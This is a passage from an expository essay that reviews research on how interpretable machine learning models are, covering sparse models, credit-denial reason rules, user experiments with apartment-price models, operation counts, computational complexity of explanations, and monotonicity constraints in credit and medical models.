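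The gap was larger on a measure closer to how a tax office might use the housing model. Bell and colleagues assumed that assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they measured how often the model was right about the houses it ranked highest. The best black box reached 85% and the best interpretable model 78%. On the student problem the two tied at 77%, but the data on absences and failed classes included the year the models had to predict, which made the task easier for every model and may have hidden differences between them. Bell and colleagues also classified models as interpretable by their type, so we can't tell from their results how accurate a score with only five features would be.

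A theoretical objection also comes from Agarwal's *Trade offs between fairness and interpretability*, which proves within a formal framework that every simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The improvement may be tiny, though, so the theorem doesn't contradict the claim that a sparse model often loses little. How much it loses depends on the problem, and a team can find out by training both kinds of model on its own data.

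### Four reasons for a refused loan

US credit regulation also reflects the idea that people can use only a few factors. Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant why, or that they have a right to know why. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose its principal reasons. The regulation sets no specific number, but the commentary adds that disclosing "more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It gives no evidence for the number four.

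This advice limits the length of the notice, not the number of inputs in the model. A lender with a twenty-factor scoring system can comply by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed, then reporting the factors with the largest shortfalls. The CFPB commentary also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, so a lender can't cite the advice about four reasons to omit a fifth principal one. A sparse model makes compliance easier, because the notice can cover every factor if the model has only four.

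An applicant could read a short notice with four accurate reasons and still not know what to do differently. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can just write "length of residence". Most people will guess that they have not lived at their address for long enough, which is a safer guess if the credit model is monotone. The lender must also name a factor such as "age of automobile" even when its connection to creditworthiness is unclear.

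### Apartment prices with the weights shown or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people can use a model better when it has fewer features or when they can see its weights. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 3,800 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model.

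Each participant saw one of two models. The smaller model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The larger model kept these three numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of the participants with a model saw its weights, and the other half saw only its prediction. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

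The design isolates the effect of presentation well. In a typical comparison, a simple model and a complex one also make different predictions, so people may do better only because one model is more accurate. Here, both models explained 82% of the variance in prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the two rounded predictions agreed.

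In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. People who were given a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. The first guess measures simulatability, and the distance between the final estimate and the prediction shows how closely people followed the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model simulated their model better than the other groups that had a model (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). People who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. This is good evidence for the proxy, at least when people can see the weights. Two weights are easy to learn and apply, but seeing eight seems to make the model harder to simulate.

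Although participants could simulate the visible two-feature model better, they did not follow it significantly more closely than the hidden eight-feature model on the ten ordinary apartments (p = 0.5). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. Following the model would have been sensible, because its predictions were more accurate on average than people's own estimates. Participants said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this had no apparent effect on their estimates. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

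### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice when the model made a mistake. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 came from the second and third bathrooms. Few buyers would pay that much for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, but the model adds the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

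People with a model gave higher estimates for both apartments than people without one. For the invented apartment, those who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who didn't (p = 0.003). Many people would expect the opposite, since the weights show exactly where the model's mistake comes from. For the real apartment, people who saw the weights made worse price estimates but did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction.

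Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out whether the effect was real and what caused it. The table shows the results for the invented apartment.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | People who saw the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Corrected the model less (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Corrected the model less (p < 0.001) |
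| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-feature model only, no simulation | Corrected the model less (p < 0.001) |
| 4, warning | 403 | Message about the unusual layout | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The second experiment shows that people weren't just confused by New York prices. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there would be a model. This let the researchers compute the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the model's prediction:

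weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and ends at $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, there was no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. But this time, seeing the weights did not stop people from correcting the mistake, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd layout when they made their own estimate.

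Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlook the three bathrooms because the weights overload them with information. They also considered anchoring, because in the first two experiments people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen, and those who simulated the model well would have guessed too high. The fourth experiment removed this guess, and visible weights still did harm. The harm disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

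The evidence fits information overload but doesn't establish it, since two weights and a constant are not much information. The weights may instead make the high price look justified, because someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 has a reason to accept it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had noted in advance that people might follow a model more if they understood how it reached its predictions. The warning would help under either explanation, since it also told people to take the layout into account in their estimates.

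People got worse at catching errors because they saw the model's weights, not because the model was short. In the fourth experiment, everyone had the two-feature model, and people who saw its weights did worse than people who didn't. The number of features may still matter somewhat. It had no significant effect on how far people corrected the price of the invented apartment in the first experiment (p = 0.29), but it did in the second and third.

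### Teachers and property workers

Bell and colleagues also asked whether potential users understand simple models better. They surveyed 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate, using models for the two problems described earlier. Each person saw one interpretable model (a linear formula or a decision tree) and one black box (a random forest, which combines many trees). Some black boxes came with SHAP explanations, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Participants predicted the model's output for one case and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

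There was no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task. Participants found the interpretable models more confusing in both surveys. They had particular trouble naming the most important feature from the tree diagrams. Of the 84 property workers who saw the linear formula, 71 gave the same answer, while the 76 who saw the tree mostly split between three features. Bell and colleagues think many of them chose the feature at the top of the tree or in one of the bottom nodes, although the instructions had told them how important each feature was.

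Bell and colleagues conclude from this that black boxes may be as explainable to users as interpretable models. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially when each person does each task only once per model. Every participant, including those with a black box, also received a ranking of the features by importance. A teacher who knows that first-year grades matter most can often guess whether the model will flag a student without understanding anything else about the model. The study had no group without information about the model, so we can't tell how much of participants' success came from common sense.

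Bell and colleagues varied the type of model rather than the number of features, so their surveys can't replicate the comparison between two features and eight, but their results fit Lipton's view that no class of model is interpretable in itself. They also cite a 2021 field study by Zejnilovic and colleagues, in which explanations made users more confident but hardly changed the quality of their decisions. That resembles the first apartment experiment, where people were more confident in the visible two-feature model but followed it no more closely.

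### How defenders of sparse models can reply

Defenders of sparse models can fairly reply to the apartment experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments their model would misprice because they could read its weights. They saw that it would add $350,000 for every bathroom and invented an apartment to exploit this. With a black box, they would have needed much more detailed testing to find the same flaw.

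Showing the weights can therefore help someone who reviews a model before anyone uses it, but hinder someone who uses it to price one apartment after another. Rudin's argument rests largely on the benefits to reviewers. A reviewer who noticed the problem could add the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms as a feature, so users would have one less mistake to catch. Neither study had participants review a model in this way, so the reply is plausible but untested.

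The participants were also lay people working with one model of one housing market. The two-feature model may have looked crude to them because it ignored six other facts they could see about each apartment, and nobody told them that using those facts would barely improve its accuracy. Doctors who know why a score leaves out some information might treat the score differently.

Being able to simulate a model is useful in itself when people have to work without a computer. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the visible two-feature model made first estimates that were closer to the predictions, apparently because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments and were applying them. This would help a field worker with a good scoring system, but these participants had learned a questionable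 weight that added $350,000 for every bathroom.

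## Number of operations needed to run a model by hand

We can rank two linear models by their number of features and two trees by their number of nodes, but neither count lets us compare a tree with a linear model or a neural network, so Billa and colleagues compared sizes only within a family of models. A hospital choosing between a tree with 40 leaves and a score with 12 features needs a measure that applies to both.

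In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Friedler, Roy and colleagues (2019) propose counting the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. Every model that runs on a computer has such a count. They use it as an admittedly crude proxy for the work a person would do, mentally or with a calculator, to reach the same answer. In effect, this quantifies Lipton's idea of simulatability.

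### Counting the steps

Friedler and colleagues rewrote the prediction code of three kinds of model in plain Python and used a program to record every operation. They distinguish arithmetic operations, which include fetching a value from memory, from Boolean ones, which are yes-or-no checks. Each split in a tree requires three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the node is a leaf, and comparing the value with the threshold. In their example, an input that passes through five splits takes 17 operations and one that passes through ten takes 32. Both figures fit 3d + 2, where d is the number of splits. The extra two operations are presumably the final check at the leaf and reading off the answer.

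To run a small decision tree by hand on an input with a = 2 and b = −1, a person checks whether a is below 0 (no), then whether b is below 1 (yes), and reaches a leaf labelled "yes". The two splits count as 8 operations.

A logistic regression computes a weighted sum s, converts it to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and outputs "yes" if the probability is at least 0.5. Suppose s = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1, with a = 2 and b = −1. Two multiplications give 1 and −0.3, and two additions give s = 0.8. The conversion takes four operations (change the sign, raise e to that power, add 1, divide) and gives about 0.69. Comparing this with 0.5 brings the total to nine operations.

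The neural networks in the study had one hidden layer with three nodes. Each node multiplies the two inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. This takes 5 operations per node, or 15 for the layer. The output node works like a logistic regression with three inputs and needs 11 more, for a total of 26.

| Model | Small example | Larger example | General formula |
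|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8 (two splits) | 17 (five splits) | 3d + 2 for d splits |
| Logistic regression | 9 (two inputs) | 15 (five inputs) | 2p + 5 for p inputs |
| Network with three hidden nodes | 26 (two inputs) | 44 (five inputs) | 6p + 14 for p inputs |

The figures for the regression and the network include only calculations. Friedler and colleagues' program also counts memory accesses, so its totals can be higher.

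Within a class of models, the operation count adds little to the older proxies. For a tree, it is three times the path length, shifted by two. For a logistic regression, it depends only on the number of inputs. The count can add new information only when we compare models from different classes.

The count also depends on the procedure. The probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is at least 0.5 exactly when the sum s is at least 0, so someone who only needs the predicted class can check the sign of s without computing the probability. This cuts the regression in the example from 9 operations to 5, and every prediction stays the same.

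### People who ran the models themselves

Friedler and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the number of operations rose. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition question and said they had fully tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked with one decision tree, one logistic regression and one neural network, in random order. The researchers trained the models on synthetic data so nobody could use knowledge of the subject.

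Participants first worked out the model's answer for one input. They then did a "what if" task, in which they worked out the answer for a slightly changed input. A defence lawyer might want to do both, to check that a client's risk score is correct and to find out whether a client of another race would have received a different one. Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in worksheets that led them through the multiplications and additions, with one page per layer for the network. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would give 50% on each task.

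| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did significantly better with trees than with logistic regression or the network on both tasks. On the "what if" task, they did better with logistic regression than with the network, and their accuracy with the network was not significantly better than chance. In simulation, the difference between those two models (64% against 60%) was not significant. A network of this kind takes about three times as many calculations as a logistic regression on the same inputs, so the number of calculations is a poor guide to how much accuracy will differ.

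Time followed the number of operations more closely, rising with it most clearly in the simulation task, and some people spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Friedler and colleagues note that this is perhaps unsurprising, because their materials made people perform each operation. The experiment shows that people take longer when they have to write out more operations, but not that they would need time in proportion to the count if they worked in their own way.

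Participants were much faster on the "what if" task. Friedler and colleagues take this as a sign that participants reasoned about the change instead of running the whole model again. But the worksheets still showed their earlier entries, so they could have reused some of the work. Many may also have guessed on the network, where only 54% were right.

For decision trees, accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Logistic regressions and neural networks each showed no clear trend. One reason may be that their operation counts covered a narrow range, since these models take the same number of operations for every input and the datasets came in only three sizes. Some participants may also not have understood the worksheets, which would hide any effect of the number of operations.

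The operation count for a tree is a rescaled path length, so the result for trees mostly confirms the importance of question depth in Piltaver and colleagues' survey. In that survey, however, depth did not significantly reduce accuracy. The results may differ because Friedler and colleagues' trees had longer paths. The example tree they print has a path with ten splits.

The results are hard to compare across model classes because the three models differed in more than their operation counts. Following arrows in a diagram is a different task from multiplying decimals, and one comparison may be much easier than one multiplication. The counts for logistic regression and neural networks also did not overlap, so the study could not compare a regression and a network of equal length. Friedler and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but the only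 models they tested at that length were networks. A stronger test would compare a very deep tree with a small network that has the same count.

### Ranking models by how hard it is to explain a decision

People often want to know more than what a model predicts. A rejected loan applicant may ask for the smallest change that would have led to approval, and answering that can take far more work than running the model once. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, rank classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and analyse four queries:

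- Minimum change required: can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision?
- Minimum sufficient reason: do some k or fewer of the inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the rest?
- Check sufficient reason: does a given set of inputs guarantee the decision?
- Count completions: if we fix some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the others lead to a "yes"?

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with their size. A polynomial-time problem can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, and theorists regard such problems as tractable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but most researchers believe that no method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". Researchers believe that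 Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

One class of models is strictly "more c-interpretable" than another for a given query if the query belongs to an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. A perceptron is a linear model that answers "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Barceló and colleagues proved the following results.

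| Query | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are never easier than trees or linear models, which agrees with the common view that networks are less interpretable. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the query. Suppose a bank approves a loan if 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ ≥ 5, and an applicant meets all four conditions. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we keep the inputs with the largest weights. The first alone guarantees a score of only 4, but the first two guarantee 7, so the smallest sufficient reason contains two inputs. This method works for every perceptron.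 In a tree, the tests on the applicant's path are always a sufficient reason, but a much smaller set may also guarantee the result, and finding the smallest one can require searching many combinations.

Counting the inputs that a model approves is easier for a decision tree than for a linear model. With a tree, a computer can start at the leaves and add up the counts on the way to the root. With a linear model, it has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, which is a version of the knapsack problem. Barceló and colleagues show that this becomes tractable if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in the scores that SLIM produces. Computers can also approximate the count efficiently for any perceptron, but not for multilayer networks unless some standard assumptions are false.

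The complexity of the four queries does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs work even for networks with a few layers. Using a finer theory and an unproven but plausible assumption, Barceló and colleagues show that minimum change is easier for a restricted kind of network with 6 layers than for one with 36. The proof only distinguishes networks whose depths differ widely, so it does not show whether 6 layers are easier than 7.

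These results describe the worst case as models grow, so they are of limited use for judging a particular model. A tree with a million nodes counts as easy for three of the queries, although nobody could read it. A network with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight input combinations, so anyone can list all its outputs in a short table. Running a model takes polynomial time in all three classes, so by this measure people should simulate them all about equally well, yet they did much better with trees. Barceló and colleagues were testing whether a formal measure would agree with what researchers already believed, and they don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

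Later work found hard queries for other models that researchers usually consider interpretable. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies contrastive explanations, which identify what would have to change to reverse a decision. Finding one is hard for decision sets (unordered collections of if-then rules) and decision lists (rules applied in order), and looking only for short explanations probably doesn't make the search tractable. According to *Additive Models Explained* (2025), how hard it is to explain a model that adds up one function per feature depends on the type of function, the type of explanation and the kind of inputs.

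### People who skip the steps

Operation counts and complexity classes describe the work of a machine that follows a fixed method, but people often choose an easier method. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted the output of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. They had a simpler model as an explanation, either a table of weights or a decision tree.

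Some students who had the weights tried to do the arithmetic but ignored small terms and estimated the rest. Others looked only at each weight's sign and judged from a bar whether the input was high or low. When they had to find a change that would reverse the prediction, some students reused one from an earlier case, which takes almost no effort but may not work in the new one.

Rawshan and colleagues built a cognitive model of these strategies, with about one second for each item read and two seconds for each calculation. It also includes a measure of how clear the evidence is:

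e = |Σ wᵣxᵣ| / Σ |wᵣxᵣ|

Each wᵣxᵣ is the contribution of one feature. If three features contribute 5, 3 and 2, they all have the same sign and e is 1. If they contribute 5, −4 and −0.5, they nearly cancel out and e is about 0.05. Both sums take three multiplications and two additions, but in the cognitive model people decide more slowly when e is low. One student described this difficulty with totals near zero, where a rough estimate can't show whether the total is positive or negative.

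A larger study with 340 participants suggests that doing more arithmetic doesn't always help. When the values were large, approximate calculation worked less well than the rougher strategy based on signs and bars. The weights helped most with wine and the tree helped most with mushrooms, although the mushroom tree was more complex than the wine tree. Based on the number of steps, one would expect the opposite. But participants had to predict the network's output, which the weights and the tree only approximated, so an explanation with more steps could still help more if it matched the network better.

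Rawshan and colleagues found that the cognitive model fitted people's answers better than several machine learning models did. They didn't compare it with a simple operation count, so we don't know how much the added psychological detail improves the fit.

Neither Rawshan and colleagues nor Friedler and colleagues tested people who know the subject. The students saw neutral labels instead of "poisonous" or "poor quality", and the earlier participants worked with meaningless data. Someone who knows the subject could skip even more steps by looking only at the feature they expect to matter most, but this fails whenever the model relies on other features.

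### Counting what a reader has to look at

One response is to count units of human reading instead of machine operations. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) does this for generalized additive models, which predict by adding up one curve per feature. It simplifies a model by smoothing some curves, replacing others with straight lines and dropping some features. Readers see the remaining curves as line graphs and the straight-line effects as bars. A search produces many versions, and a designer can pick one that suitably balances accuracy and estimated reading effort.

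To estimate the effort, Abdul and colleagues divide each curve into visual chunks wherever it changes direction. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and therefore three chunks. The cognitive load is proportional to

C + αL + βB

where C is the number of chunks in all the curves, L the number of straight-line graphs and B the number of bars. The weights α and β express how demanding a straight line or a bar is compared with one chunk of a curve.

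These weights are estimates based on how long 305 people took to study and memorise charts about Boston house prices. A regression on the logarithm of reading time gave coefficients of about 0.039 for a chunk of a curve, 0.071 for a straight-line graph and 0.048 for a bar. The full regression, which also included age and how well people recalled the charts, explained only 34% of the variation.

Abdul and colleagues report α as 1.83, which is the ratio of a straight line to a chunk. By the same calculation, β should be about 1.23, but they report 0.686, which is roughly the ratio of a bar to a straight line. Using the reported β in the formula underestimates the load of a bar chart.

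Another unexpected result was that, for a fixed number of curves, people spent slightly less time when the curves had more chunks. Abdul and colleagues suggest that readers process several chunks at once. Some readers may also have given up on memorising the most irregular curves. But the number of chunks per curve barely varied, so the study could not properly separate the effect of more chunks from that of more curves. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) address the same question by counting each curve's local maxima and minima.

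In Abdul and colleagues' main study, 398 people each saw one of three explanations of house prices: a sparse linear model drawn as bars, a full additive model with many curves, or a COGAM model that mixed the two. As expected from the load estimate, people read the sparse and mixed explanations faster than the full one and remembered them better, but they did not report significantly less mental effort. In both of the team's studies, fewer than a quarter of those who started passed the chart-reading test, so the results apply to people who are unusually good with charts.

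The order reversed when participants could see the charts again and had to say how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another. Abdul and colleagues found the largest errors with the sparse linear model and the smallest with the full additive model. People can read two heights off a curve and subtract, but with a bar they have to multiply the weight by the change. One participant complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math".

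## Monotonicity in credit and medical models

COGAM's load estimate adds a visual chunk wherever a curve changes direction. A monotone effect's curve has no such changes, so someone who sees it rise or fall in one place knows that it never goes the other way.

Lenders have long built monotonicity into scorecards, which add up points for each answer on an application. A designer can check that the points for income never fall as income rises. According to *Trusted AI*, an article from FICO, which sells credit scores, ordinary machine learning almost never produces a fully monotone model unless someone imposes constraints.

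If a monotone model rejects one applicant, it must also reject everyone who is no better on any input. A loan officer can use this to check decisions for consistency without knowing the model's weights. An applicant who learns that income counted against them can be sure that a higher income would not have lowered their score, all else equal.

But most pairs of applicants can't be compared in this way. If five inputs vary independently and ties are rare, one of two random applicants is at least as good as the other on every input only about 6% of the time (2 in 2⁵). With ten inputs, this falls to 0.2%. The real figures will be higher, since people with high incomes also tend to have savings, but monotonicity still doesn't determine how to rank two applicants when one has more income and the other has a longer credit history.

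### How much a direction leaves open

Suppose a lender asks only whether an applicant has a steady job and whether they have savings. Of the 16 possible approval rules, six are non-decreasing in both inputs: approve everyone, approve no one, require a job, require savings, require both, or accept either.

With five yes-or-no inputs there are 32 kinds of applicant and 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Only 7,581 are increasing in every input. This count, known as a Dedekind number, includes rules that ignore some inputs. Monotonicity excludes all but one in about 570,000 rules.

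The remaining rules can still give different decisions for almost every applicant. "Approve anyone who meets at least one condition" and "approve only those who meet all five" are both increasing, but they give opposite decisions for 30 of the 32 kinds of applicant. A reader who knows all five directions, and that the lender approves some people and refuses others, can predict the decision only for someone who meets every condition or none. Seeing the lender refuse someone who meets three conditions would settle the outcome for eight kinds of applicant, including that one.

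Monotonicity also doesn't determine the size of an effect. The predictions of the two-feature apartment model in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments rose with both inputs, but the model still overvalued extra bathrooms. Monotonicity doesn't determine how features interact, either. A monotone credit model could count savings equally for applicants with and without jobs, or only for those with jobs.

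### Lattice models

Linear models are easy to make monotonic, but many problems need curves and interactions. In *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015) developed a more flexible model at Google that still guarantees monotonicity, a guarantee they had found to be a key interpretability issue in practice. Their example is the price of a used car, which should never rise with mileage, although a model trained on a few noisy sales may predict that it does.

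Their model is a table of outputs for extreme cases, and it fills in everything between them by interpolation. For a loan model with two inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, the table has four entries:

| | Shortest time in job (y = 0) | Longest time in job (y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest income (x = 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Highest income (x = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The score of any other applicant is a weighted average of the four entries, and closer entries count for more:

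f(x, y) = 0.1(1 − x)(1 − y) + 0.5x(1 − y) + 0.3(1 − x)y + 0.9xy

For x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, the weights are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, and the score is 0.6. If the same applicant had the longest time in a job, the score would be 0.78.

Subtracting the top row from the bottom row gives 0.4 and 0.6. The slope in x is 0.4(1 − y) + 0.6y, a weighted average of these differences, so it is always positive and the score rises with income. Comparing the columns gives 0.2 and 0.4, so the score also rises with time in a job. Four comparisons are therefore enough to prove monotonicity for every possible applicant. Gupta and colleagues show that, with any number of inputs, the model is increasing in an input exactly when each pair of neighbouring entries that differ only in that input is in the right order. For D inputs with two levels each, there are 2ᴰ entries and D·2ᴰ⁻¹ comparisons.

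Training chooses the entries that minimise the prediction error, subject to these inequalities. If noise in the data would otherwise put a high-income entry below its low-income neighbour, the constraints keep it at least as high. The designer can also leave some inputs unconstrained. With a standard measure of error the problem is convex, so any locally best table is also the best overall. Gupta and colleagues lose convexity when they also learn a curve for rescaling each raw input, which lets an extra $10,000 affect the prediction more at a low income than at a high one. These curves must also be monotone for the guarantee to hold for the raw inputs.

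They tested models with up to sixteen inputs and report accuracy similar to that of random forests. They also argue that people can read the entries individually, since each is the model's output for a particular case. With two levels per input, this is realistic for three inputs, which need 8 entries, but sixteen inputs need 65,536. Checking that the larger table is monotonic takes up to 524,288 comparisons. A computer can make them all, but a reader learns little beyond the direction of each effect.

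Other models can be harder to check. In a decision tree, a programmer has to compare every pair of leaves, which means 2,016 pairs for a tree with 64 leaves. For polynomials, requiring every coefficient to be positive is sufficient but excludes some monotone functions, such as x + y − 0.5xy, which increases in both inputs between 0 and 1. Positive weights also make a standard neural network monotone, but Gupta and colleagues cite a proof by Daniels and Velikova that such a network may need as many hidden layers as it has inputs to approximate every monotone function. Other methods only penalise violations at sampled points, so violations can remain between those points.

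### Rules that neurologists would follow

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) tested the appeal of monotone rules in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*. They used a rule learner, FOCL, to screen for early dementia from patients' age, sex, education and answers to two short cognitive tests. Some of its rules counted wrong answers as signs of health. One classified a patient as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

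FOCL builds a rule by adding one condition at a time. Pazzani and colleagues declared the expected direction for each variable and kept FOCL from considering any condition that violated it. Accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them. Lists learned without the constraints contained 4.65 conditions on average, 2.13 of which violated the expected directions. The researchers explain that several conditions are often about equally informative, so the algorithm may pick an odd one by chance. When they reversed all the expected directions, accuracy fell to 88.1%.

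They then printed 16 lists of each kind and asked two neurologists to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one.

| | Without constraints | With constraints | Correlation with violations | Correlation with number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The correlations measure only the strength of the relationship with willingness. For both neurologists, violations were more strongly related to willingness than length was. This gives some background to Pazzani's complaint in 2000 that researchers had no evidence for treating size as the only thing that matters. The first neurologist worked on the project and knew its aim, but the second, who did neither, showed a similar increase. The second neurologist's average of 2.38 is still poor for rules that someone might want to use in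 a clinic.

*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), by the same researchers, reported results from two problems, dementia screening and the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were again more willing on average to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others.

The neurologists may have rejected the strange rules because they understood them. In Fürnkranz and colleagues' terms, the constrained rules were more justifiable, because they conflicted less with the reader's prior knowledge, but not necessarily more comprehensible. Rules in which every effect ran steadily in the wrong direction would be just as monotone, and the neurologists would presumably have rejected those too. A test of monotonicity itself would have to include such rules.

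### Clinicians choosing between two models

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) compared models too complex to print on a sheet of paper. They used the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict whether each would be alive ten years after treatment. After surveying five clinicians, they settled on nine features, such as age and tumour stage, that should only ever lower survival as they increase. A large ensemble of trees broke this expectation for several of these features, even after training on 68,345 patients.

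Vallon and colleagues looked for violations of monotonicity by setting a feature to the same value for every patient, averaging the predictions, and plotting the average for each value. Such a plot can reveal a violation but can't rule one out, because the average can fall even if the prediction rises for some patients. They then trained the same kind of model with monotonicity constraints. It performed better than the unconstrained model when trained on 100 or 200 patients and about equally well when trained on more.

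Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two bar charts, one for the constrained model and one for the unconstrained model, each showing the five features that contributed most to that model's prediction. They chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed. Clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two models' explanations were further apart (p = 0.031), and each additional unit of distance multiplied the odds by about 1.3.

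This suggests that clinicians can recognise a constrained model when the difference is large enough. But the charts showed contributions for one patient at a time, so the clinicians didn't see how a prediction would change with tumour stage, which is the relationship monotonicity constrains. Only one clinician judged each patient, and the study again measured preference. Neither these clinicians nor the neurologists had to predict a model's output, so their choices don't show whether monotonicity improves simulation. An experiment could test this by having people predict the effect of changing one input in models that differ only in whether they are monotone.

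Credit research has the same gap. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes lenders as facing a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and measures the relative change in performance when monotonicity constraints are added. That measure can show how much performance a lender gives up, but not how much easier the model becomes to understand.

### Learning rising, falling and U-shaped relationships

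Psychologists have studied a related question in function-learning experiments, where a participant repeatedly sees the value of one quantity, predicts another, and then finds out the correct answer. In experiments by Brehmer and others from the 1970s on, people learned increasing relationships faster than decreasing ones, and had more trouble with relationships that change direction, such as U-shapes. People also tend to extrapolate in a straight line beyond the range they have seen.

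Other researchers ran experiments in which each participant learned from the previous participant's answers. The answers tended to drift towards a rising straight line, which suggests that people expect one before they see any data.

These results only partly support the proxy. Decreasing effects were harder to learn than increasing ones, though both are monotone. Byun's *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* also found that people learned straight lines more easily than other monotone functions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from effects that are increasing or straight. A designer could easily get part of this benefit by choosing which outcome the model predicts. In the prostate cancer model, all nine constrained features lower the chance of survival, so they would all raise the predicted chance of death if the model predicted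 death instead.

Byun's participants also fell back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well. If doctors do the same, they will assume that the model predicts a worse prognosis for a later tumour stage, whether or not it does. Constraining the model in that direction would make their assumption correct. But participants in these experiments had to infer the relationship from examples, and a U-shape may cause much less trouble on a graph, where people can see it at once.

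### Asthma in the pneumonia model

Lipton's example of a model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a rule learner trained on the data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk.

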